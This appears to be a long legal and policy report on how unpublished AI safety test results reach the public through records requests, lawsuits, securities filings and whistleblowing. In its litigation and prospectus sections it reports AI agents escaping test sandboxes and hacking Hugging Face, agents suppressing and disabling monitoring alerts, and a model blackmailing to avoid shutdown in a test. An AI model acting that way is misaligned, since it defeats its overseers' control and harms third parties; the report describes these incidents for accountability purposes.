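The best-known successful freedom-of-information request to DSIT was about a minister's use of ChatGPT, not about testing. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge of the department, and New Scientist published them in March 2025. They included a question about which podcasts Kyle should appear on. The request established that a minister's conversations with a chatbot on official business can be government records, and that DSIT would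 release them.

Other people soon tried the same thing and failed. On March 14 somebody asked for the prompts and answers of four more ministers in the department. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it had the information but refused the request as "vexatious", which in the UK act can mean that a request is too much work. The department argued that exempt passages were scattered through a substantial volume of material, and that going through it all would be a "grossly oppressive burden". It suggested asking about particular ministers, officials or teams.

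A few days later, another person asked only for a copy of Stokel-Walker's request and the department's first response. DSIT's *Copy of an FOI response about Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) shows that the department withheld this copy as well, though New Scientist had already published an article based on the records.

Requests for AI test results could also be refused as too burdensome. A request for "all AISI's test results" would cover a huge number of transcripts, many containing dangerous passages, and the department could refuse it without discussing national security or the public interest. A request for a two-page summary of one test on one model would be much harder to call oppressive.

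The Information Commissioner has also considered the department's use of the national security exemption, section 24, in a case about the 2024 general election. DSIT said it did not have the first of the three things requested, and refused the other two under that exemption. During the Commissioner's investigation, the department released one of these in full and the other, a report, with redactions. In November 2025 the Commissioner upheld the redactions. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) notes that the decision is under appeal at the tribunal.

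Although the requester formally lost, the complaint led to the release of one complete set of information and some or most of a report that the department had first refused to release. A refusal to release an AISI evaluation would be worth complaining about for the same reason, since the Commissioner's staff would ask the department to justify withholding each passage. But the decision suggests that the Commissioner will accept national security redactions in a report once the department has released the rest.

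None of these requests was for AISI's test results, so they are only indirect evidence of how the department would treat a request that was. Fennick 4 would make a fairly good first case, because AISI tested it and Fennick's own safety report is still missing. A journalist could ask DSIT for the final summary of AISI's biological tests on Fennick 4, with any dangerous details removed, and separately for the dates of the tests and of AISI's messages to Fennick about the results. Even if the department withheld the summary, the dates could show whether Fennick had received AISI's findings before it released the model. The journalist could not get Fennick's internal memo this way, and could get the company's own virology scores only if Fennick had sent them to AISI.

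## Investigations, lawsuits and securities filings

A prosecutor or an opponent in a lawsuit can demand Fennick's internal memo, the virology scores and the transcripts behind them. But the public may never see any of it, because most of what companies hand over in American lawsuits stays with the lawyers.

### How a document gets into the open court file

Suppose California's attorney general investigates why Fennick released Fennick 4 without the report that SB 53 requires. The office can start with an investigative subpoena, an order to hand over documents or answer questions before anyone has sued. If Fennick refuses or sends only part of what the office wants, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. If Fennick sends the memo, the investigators can read it but generally can't publish it, because California's Government Code makes it an offence for them to disclose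 subpoenaed material, with a few exceptions such as testimony in court.

Once the attorney general sues, the case moves to discovery, the stage in which each side must give the other relevant documents. A judge can cut back a demand that would cost far more than it is worth, but discovery still produces huge amounts of raw material. In the copyright cases that newspapers and authors brought against OpenAI in New York, for example, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which only the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts can study.

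A protective order forbids anyone who receives a confidential document in discovery to use it outside the case. The two sides usually agree on its terms before they exchange any documents. Companies tend to mark documents confidential liberally, since nobody reviews the markings unless the other side objects, and Fennick would certainly mark its memo. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a judge could stop even a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery in its own case. The Court reasoned that the newspaper had the information only because a court had forced its opponent to provide it, and that discovery had not traditionally been open to the public.

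The public may gain a right to see the document once someone files it with the court. The Supreme Court recognised a general right to inspect court records in *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978), and many courts also find one in the First Amendment. Because the right exists to let the public check what judges do, it covers documents that a judge might rely on, but not a memo that stays in a lawyer's office. The attorney general could make the right apply to Fennick's memo by quoting it in a complaint, attaching it to a motion or showing it to a jury.

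Fennick would then ask the judge to seal it. In a California state court, it would have to identify an interest that outweighs the public's right of access, show that openness would probably harm that interest, and ask the judge to seal no more than necessary. A passage on how to design a pathogen would easily pass this test, but a sentence in which a manager worries about bad publicity should not. The rule doesn't apply to papers that the parties file only for a discovery dispute, where the most interesting documents often first turn up.

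Federal courts in the western states similarly require "compelling reasons" to seal a document that bears on the merits of a case, but only "good cause" to seal other documents. Reporters and campaign groups can join a case just to ask for unsealing, as the Center for Auto Safety did in a lawsuit over an allegedly dangerous electrical part in Chrysler cars. The trial judge applied the weaker test and kept the papers sealed, but in 2016 the Ninth Circuit sent the matter back with instructions to apply the stricter one.

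A motion to unseal applies only to documents filed with the court. If Fennick settles early, its memo may never be filed, and protective orders commonly require the other side to return or destroy its copies.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. On October 1, his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had served a subpoena the day before, as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI told reporters that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

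Less than seven weeks later, on November 16, Bonta sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This is one side's account, but if it's roughly right, the state's subpoenas had by then produced little that wasn't already public.

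The complaint made public one new fact, OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

The number is hard to interpret. As IBTimes UK points out, these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that opened a web page it should not have opened might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. To judge the figure, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI counts as a loss of control and how many test runs it reviewed. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding this sort of detail.

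#### The charge of deception

California alleges that OpenAI's tests were dangerous and that the company misled people about them. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold the models. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, for weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began.

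That last point seems the most damaging, because a company that constantly monitors its tests should not need the victim to tell it about a hack that lasted two and a half days. The state's criticism of OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during testing is less convincing. Anthropic also removes them, and a developer can hardly find out what a model can do with them in place.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California seemed to be picking on one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He added that since the hack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, but that doesn't make OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring accurate, and what OpenAI published after July can't correct what it told customers before then.

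The state relies heavily on OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites, for instance, OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. As under SB 53, publishing such findings makes a developer easier to accuse, though a company that openly describes the gaps in its monitoring is less exposed to the charge of hiding them.

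#### What the state wants

California asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up the profits from its alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI.

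When the violation is a misleading statement, courts can count each communication separately. Johnson & Johnson had marketed pelvic mesh implants in California without properly describing their risks. The trial judge penalized the company $1,250 for each of some 275,000 misleading communications, and an appeals court upheld $302 million of the total in 2022. Bonta would have to persuade a court to count OpenAI's assurances similarly.

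No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. If OpenAI's first attempts to have the case dismissed fail, the state can use discovery to demand the records of all 80 incidents.

Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and that Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 states seeking information about the hack. Reporters won't get much from the FTC's files while it investigates, because a federal statute exempts material that companies hand over under the agency's compulsory orders from FOIA requests.

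### Why a voluntary promise can create liability

Nobody required OpenAI to tell the public how it monitored its tests, but when a company makes such a claim to customers, consumer protection law requires the claim to be true.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A "fraudulent" practice is easier to prove than ordinary fraud because the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer relied on its statement. The state can also base an "unlawful" claim on a breach of another law.

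Since its 1998 case against the website host GeoCities, the FTC has treated false privacy promises as deception, although American companies mostly chose for themselves what their privacy policies promised. A safety framework is similar in that the company writes it voluntarily and customers may choose the company because of it.

A developer might argue that its safety reports contribute to a public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument about press releases and letters from the 1990s, in which it answered criticism of its Asian suppliers by claiming that workers there were treated well. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that these statements were commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The case settled before any court decided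 whether the claims were false. The ruling should help California against OpenAI, whose claims about its testing are also factual claims about its own operations.

A statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. A promise about the future is usually deceptive only if the company did not intend to keep it when it made it. Google told reporters that its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming" and later published it, so a prosecutor would have had little evidence of deception. Fennick's promise in May of a full safety report would make a stronger case, but the attorney general would need evidence from Fennick's internal messages that it never planned to publish one. If Fennick had also told customers that the model "passed all our safety tests", the case would be much simpler, because two virology scores above the danger threshold would be enough to show that the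 claim was untrue.

The same theory can cover harms that SB 53 leaves out. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive trade practices law, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had addicted minors. According to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026), the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls. By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users.

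#### A private lawsuit against five developers

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to Bonta's. It says the companies have been frank about the dangers, quoting their leaders at length on catastrophe, but argues that they are going ahead without a realistic plan to prevent harm.

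Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property. A nonprofit can sometimes meet that test by showing that it diverted staff time to fighting the practice. The state's Supreme Court accepted this in a 2023 case about the insurer Aetna. The companies will presumably argue that the nonprofits want a court to set AI policy, and a judge may well agree. But if the case gets past that stage, the plaintiffs could demand safety records from five leading developers at once, which no state has tried in a single lawsuit.

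### Meta's chatbot tests in a New Mexico courtroom

New Mexico's case against Meta shows a developer's internal test results coming out at trial. The state had sued in 2023, mainly over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. During the trial in February 2026, its lawyers presented the results of tests in which Meta had tried to provoke a chatbot product into breaking the company's own content rules. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, discussed them as an expert witness. According to Axios, the report was dated June 6, 2025 and gave these failure rates:

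| Subject of the test conversations | Share in which the chatbot failed |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

Meta replied that the test results were the reason it never launched the product. If so, the testing served its purpose. The numbers also don't measure how often an ordinary teenager would have had such a conversation, since the testers were trying to make the chatbot fail. But a parent deciding whether to trust Meta's other chatbots would have wanted to know that one version failed two times in three on child exploitation, and Meta had not published that result.

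The public learned of the results about eight months after the date of the report, which is quick for litigation. This was partly luck, because New Mexico had sued long before Meta ran the tests and the trial began soon afterwards. Someone who sued today over a test from last month might wait years for a trial.

The verdict also shows how a jury may treat differences between a company's public assurances and its internal research. Prosecutors argued that statements by executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, often did not match Meta's own studies (Fortune, 2026). Meta's lawyer had told jurors that the company repeatedly warned users that harmful content got past its safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026) quotes the lawyer as saying, "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone."

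The jury sided with the state on March 24, finding that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). Jurors counted thousands of separate violations, which brought the penalty to $375 million. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) estimated that the state could have won more than $2 billion. The verdict was about social media, so it doesn't establish that keeping the chatbot results private was illegal. Still, Meta's general warnings did not prevent the verdict, and similar warnings may not protect an AI developer.

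### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business also put many internal documents in the court file. They include emails among the founders from the company's first years, and a deposition in which its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed his memo to the board about Altman's honesty. In May 2026, during the trial, a coalition of more than 50 organisations wrote to Bonta about the new evidence, which the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes as relating to governance failures and the abandonment of the company's charitable mission.

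All this is useful for judging whether OpenAI's leaders keep their word, but the documents that attracted attention were about control and money, and don't seem to have included safety test results. Lawyers ask for documents that help them win, and Musk's claims did not depend on whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A lawsuit is therefore likely to reveal test results only if the dispute is about safety or the results happen to help one side, as they did in New Mexico.

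Developers can use discovery as well. In the same case, OpenAI sent subpoenas to the Midas Project and to Nathan Calvin of Encode, both critics of the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the company demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, said that the company wanted to uncover ties to competitors, and Calvin called the subpoena intimidation. A small organisation that collects information from insiders has to consider the cost of answering such a demand and the chance that the documents name its sources.

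### What securities law makes a company disclose

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists what a company that sells shares to the public must disclose in each filing, including the main factors that make the investment risky and any known trends or uncertainties likely to affect the company's finances. US law has no general rule that a company must disclose everything investors would like to know.

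Most of these duties depend on whether a fact is "material". The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For something that might happen, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude, under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). If Fennick is worth $50 billion and its staff see a 1% chance that misuse of Fennick 4 will bankrupt it, the expected loss to shareholders is $500 million, which sounds material. But judges don't do this calculation, and the 1% estimate would be hard to defend.

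The materiality calculation also leaves out harm to the public, such as deaths in an epidemic. It counts only shareholders' losses, which can't exceed the value of the company. A test result that should worry the public may be immaterial to investors if nobody expects it to affect sales, fines or the share price.

#### When silence is allowed

The strictest liability applies to a registration statement, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

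After that, investors mostly rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in buying and selling securities. Part (b) of the rule covers false statements and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether part (b) also covers saying nothing. A Macquarie subsidiary stored products including a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. New international shipping rules were about to cut demand for the oil sharply, but Macquarie's filings did not discuss them. When the company announced that customers were giving up storage, its share price fell by about 41% and an investor sued.

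The court ruled unanimously for Macquarie, holding that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a half-truth but not over pure silence, even if an SEC rule required the company to speak. The justices compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out required information, and Section 11 still covers omissions from a registration statement.

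Fennick already has listed shares, so *Macquarie* would help it. If its annual report never mentions biological tests, an investor can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over that silence. But if the report assures investors that Fennick's models "remain below dangerous thresholds", the two virology scores make the assurance false. Between these cases, Fennick might warn that its tests "could" reveal dangerous abilities when they already had. In a similar case in 2021, the Ninth Circuit held that investors could sue Google's parent company, which had warned of possible privacy problems without disclosing that it had found one in its social network, Google+. The court reasoned that a warning about what might happen can mislead people if it has already happened.

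A cautious lawyer might conclude from this that Fennick should say as little as possible about its tests. Securities law can penalize a company for a misleading account of a safety evaluation, but it often gives the company no reason to publish any account at all.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on June 1, 2026, and the statement became public on October 26. The risk section takes up 93 of its 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

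Commentators expected a lot from Anthropic's prospectus. Before the filing, The State of AI argued that warning about catastrophe had carried little risk for Anthropic and had even helped its brand, whereas in a prospectus the company would be legally liable for the warnings it gave potential investors. That is true, but liability gives a company much more reason to list every danger it can think of than to say how likely each one is or what the tests showed.

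In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could resist shutdown. The most important admission about safety testing is probably that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The company also cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of autonomous AI producing unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It had already described three such incidents on its website.

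The filing seems to have revealed no safety test result that Anthropic had not already published. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes a warning that future models might show "behaviour resembling blackmail" to avoid being shut down. In May 2025 Anthropic had reported in a system card that Claude Opus 4 did this in 84% of runs of one fictional test scenario. An investor who read only the prospectus would have learned that such behaviour was possible, but not that Anthropic had already measured it in a test. The omission probably isn't unlawful, because the card was public and investors could have read it.

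In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. He was comparing the filing's warnings with what Anthropic says elsewhere, while reporters who called them extreme were comparing them with other companies' filings. His comparison is better for judging disclosure. The new fact he found most striking was that Anthropic still had most of the money it had ever raised.

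According to the nonprofits' complaint against the five developers, Anthropic's later amendment, dated November 10, stated that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. The nonprofits quoted this statement against the company within days.

#### Records that a listing makes available

Outsiders can still learn more from how the filing changed between drafts. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company that starts with a confidential draft must make every draft public at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. A reporter can compare the June draft with the October version to see how Anthropic changed its description of its models' behaviour after the summer's hacks. The SEC also publishes its letters to the company and the company's replies, usually no sooner than 20 business days after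 it finishes a review. Anthropic went public in November, so its correspondence might start to appear in mid-December. If the SEC's staff asked Anthropic to support a claim about safety, the correspondence should include the question and at least part of the answer.

A listed company must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. The rule is about damage to the company's own systems and data, so it fits a theft of model weights well but is a poor fit for an AI agent breaking into somebody else's systems.

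Delaware law also lets shareholders of companies incorporated there, including Anthropic, inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. They need some credible evidence of wrongdoing, so wanting to see test results is not enough. Boeing's shareholders used this right after the two 737 MAX crashes. In 2021 a judge let them sue the directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. The judge's opinion, which is public, drew extensively on the board's internal records. The case settled for $237.5 million.

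In 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, limiting it mostly to formal records such as minutes and papers given to directors. The company can also insist on confidentiality, so a shareholder may have to sue before the public sees anything. If Fennick is also a Delaware corporation, its shareholders could probably get the memo about the virology tests only if someone had shown it to the board.

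## Whistleblowing by employees

About a dozen people at Fennick have read the memo about its virology tests, and any of them could describe it to an outsider without waiting for a subpoena. Whether that would be lawful depends on who the outsider is and what the results show about the company.

An employee who talks runs two risks. The company may fire or demote them, and it may sue them for revealing a trade secret or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower laws mostly deal with the first risk, by naming the people to whom an employee can report a problem without punishment. This is roughly how the law answers an employee who wants to reveal an unpublished test result:

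| Who would hear the result | Employee in California | Employee in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes, if the result suggests a breach of law or, for safety staff, a catastrophic risk | Yes, if it suggests a breach of law or a danger to anyone's health or safety |
| Regulator | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, if the regulator is on an official list for that subject |
| The employee's own lawyer | Yes, in confidence, to report a suspected breach of law | Yes, to get legal advice |
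| Legislator | Yes, when giving evidence to an official inquiry about a breach of law, or when reporting fraud on a listed company's shareholders to a member of Congress; otherwise doubtful | Yes, for a member of the House of Commons, on much the same conditions as for a regulator |
| Journalist | No | Yes, but only on strict conditions |

### What California protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code has long barred employers from punishing an employee who tells a government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate about something the employee reasonably believes is illegal. The section became much more useful for reports about safety tests when SB 53 made some failures to disclose illegal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now report that a large developer failed to publish a transparency report,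 misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own safety framework.

Fennick released Fennick 4 without the report that SB 53 requires. Any of its Californian employees, whether a biologist or a salesperson, could therefore tell the attorney general and cite the two scores above the danger threshold as evidence of what Fennick left out.

Their position would be weaker if Fennick had posted a brief but accurate summary, because the full scores might then show no breach of law, however alarming they were. SB 53 fills part of this gap with a second protection, which doesn't require a breach but applies only to a "covered employee". The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines this as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

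The biologists who ran Fennick's virology tests would almost certainly qualify, and the salesperson would not. Other employees' status is less clear. Theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading of the definition includes everyone who works on information security, while a narrow reading includes only the team that deals with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI expects that most people whose work relates to safety are covered, but thinks a court may have to decide.

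A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" if it results from a catastrophic risk, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But the law defines catastrophic risk as narrowly here as it does for published reports. The institute points out that an employee can hardly calculate whether a new kind of danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count. New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person.

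A covered employee can take such a warning to the attorney general, a "federal authority", a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report their own incidents there. SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes public, even if the danger is imminent.

Reports to the attorney general are exempt from records requests, so they will not normally become public, although the attorney general may pass them to lawmakers, the governor or other authorities. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report of combined, anonymised information from them. Readers may learn from it roughly how many employees came forward, but not which test results they described.

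#### The anonymous channel

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and breaches. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and pass the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It may leave out an officer or director the employee has accused.

The quarterly rule could help shareholders, who can mostly inspect only what has reached the board. If a biologist described the memo through the anonymous channel, the directors would have to receive that description within three months, and shareholders with evidence of wrongdoing could ask to inspect it.

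An anonymous employee may still be identified, because only about a dozen people know what the memo contains and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a company to look for the person who reported it. Under the law, good faith is enough to use the channel, but an employee whom the company identifies and retaliates against can sue only if they had "reasonable cause" for the report.

#### Remedies

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that their whistleblowing probably contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. These rules help employees a good deal, because employers rarely write down that they fired someone for complaining.

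A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force if the company appeals. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules. Large developers won't worry about $10,000, but they may worry about a lawsuit from an employee who has lost a well-paid job and valuable shares.

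### The dispute over late amendments

Earlier drafts of California's AI law protected more of the people who might report dangers. One draft covered "an employee" who reported a critical risk, without limiting the protection to safety staff, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Later changes removed contractors, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) concluded that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

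The Institute for Law & AI, which criticises SB 53 in other respects, gives the best defence of limiting some whistleblower protections to employees responsible for preventing incidents. These employees are usually best placed to judge incidents, so their reports should be better informed. Every employee can still report a breach of the law, and the definition of covered employees is fairly broad.

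This is a reasonable defence of limiting which employees are protected, though the attorney general could instead ignore poorly informed reports. It doesn't justify excluding contractors. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and run safety evaluations, so some of the people who know most about unpublished results have no protection under SB 53. A contractor who has worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that they are an employee, but few would want to risk their career on that argument.

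Section 1102.5 should stop Fennick's outside laboratory from firing its Californian staff for reporting a breach of the law, but it does not stop Fennick from replacing the laboratory with one whose staff are less likely to report.

### Lawyers, trade secrets and the press

An employee who is safe from dismissal may still fear a lawsuit over trade secrets. Since 2016, a provision of federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given people immunity from such lawsuits under both federal and state trade-secret laws, as long as they meet three conditions:

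- They disclose the secret in confidence.
- They disclose it to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer.
- Their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. People may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal, and someone who sues over retaliation may give it to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. An employer must mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements. Otherwise, it can't claim extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a trade-secret case.

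A lawyer is therefore the safest person for a Fennick employee to tell first. The lawyer can work out whether the two scores reveal a breach of law, which agency to tell, and whether the employee is covered. The lawyer can also approach the agency, because the immunity applies to indirect disclosures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, refers them to lawyers who work for free.

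The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press, because a reporter is neither an official nor a lawyer and a disclosure meant for publication isn't confidential. Congress allowed disclosure to people who could act on a secret without destroying its commercial value, as publication would.

The immunity also doesn't protect an employee who thinks a test result is dangerous but sees no violation of law, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files the employee had no permission to open. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee of an insurance company had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim early in the case because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity covered him. A Fennick employee who copied thousands of transcripts to prove a point about two scores would risk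 a similar lawsuit.

A safety test score may not be a trade secret, but a confidentiality agreement can still cover it. American employers can also usually fire people for any reason the law doesn't prohibit.

Boeing fired two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weaknesses in the company's internal controls. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against them because the act covers reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not to the press. The auditors would have had a much better case if they had taken the same information to a member of Congress.

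### Members of Congress and the stalled federal bill

Sarbanes-Oxley can protect whistleblowers at Fennick, which has listed shares, and since November 2026 also at Anthropic. If Fennick's annual report assured investors that its models were below dangerous thresholds, an employee who reasonably believed this was securities fraud could give the virology scores to a member of Congress or to the SEC. The SEC pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties.

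The law is less clear when a test result has nothing to do with shareholders. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the term "federal authority" in SB 53 may not include members of Congress. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give evidence to a public body conducting a hearing or inquiry, so a Californian employee would be safer waiting for an invitation from a committee than sending documents to a sympathetic senator. New York's whistleblower law is broader and expressly covers disclosures to members of Congress and state legislatures.

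A legislator can also make the result public without fear of being sued, which a regulator usually can't. The Constitution protects what members of Congress say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put them in its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that he could not be prosecuted for it. A legislator who received Fennick's scores could likewise read them into the record at a hearing.

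A proposed federal law would make members of Congress a clearer choice for employees who want to report concerns. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger. Employees would not have to predict 50 deaths for a danger to qualify. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would also cover contractors and former employees.

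According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill would allow employees to warn Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice the pay they had lost. Like SB 53, the bill would not protect disclosures to the press.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the Hugging Face hack in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* to explain why the danger standard matters. If an OpenAI employee had noticed before the test that the model might escape and had warned an agency, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them, because federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. Koch founded AIWI, so the three are hardly neutral, but this part of their argument is hard to dispute, since a model that might break out of a test is dangerous even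 if nobody has broken a law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has wide support but has not passed. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups endorsed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

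The bill's best chance of passing may be as part of another law. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* described negotiations over the final bill as still under way, and it's unclear whether the amendment will survive them.

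### Going public in the European Union

European law allows an employee to go to the press in some cases. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states have written into their national laws, protects people who make information about a breach of EU law public if one of several conditions in Article 15, headed *Public Disclosures*, applies:

- They have reported the breach to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and there was no appropriate action in time.
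- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is itself involved.

The authority normally has three months to respond, or up to six in justified cases. The directive also ensures that employees are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they meet its conditions and reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. The American immunity does not protect an employee who talks to a reporter.

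The AI Act applies this directive to breaches of its own rules (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). The protection began only on August 2, 2026, as the Commission had warned (quoted in Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). Before then, an employee had to argue that a problem with an AI model also broke EU law on a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy.

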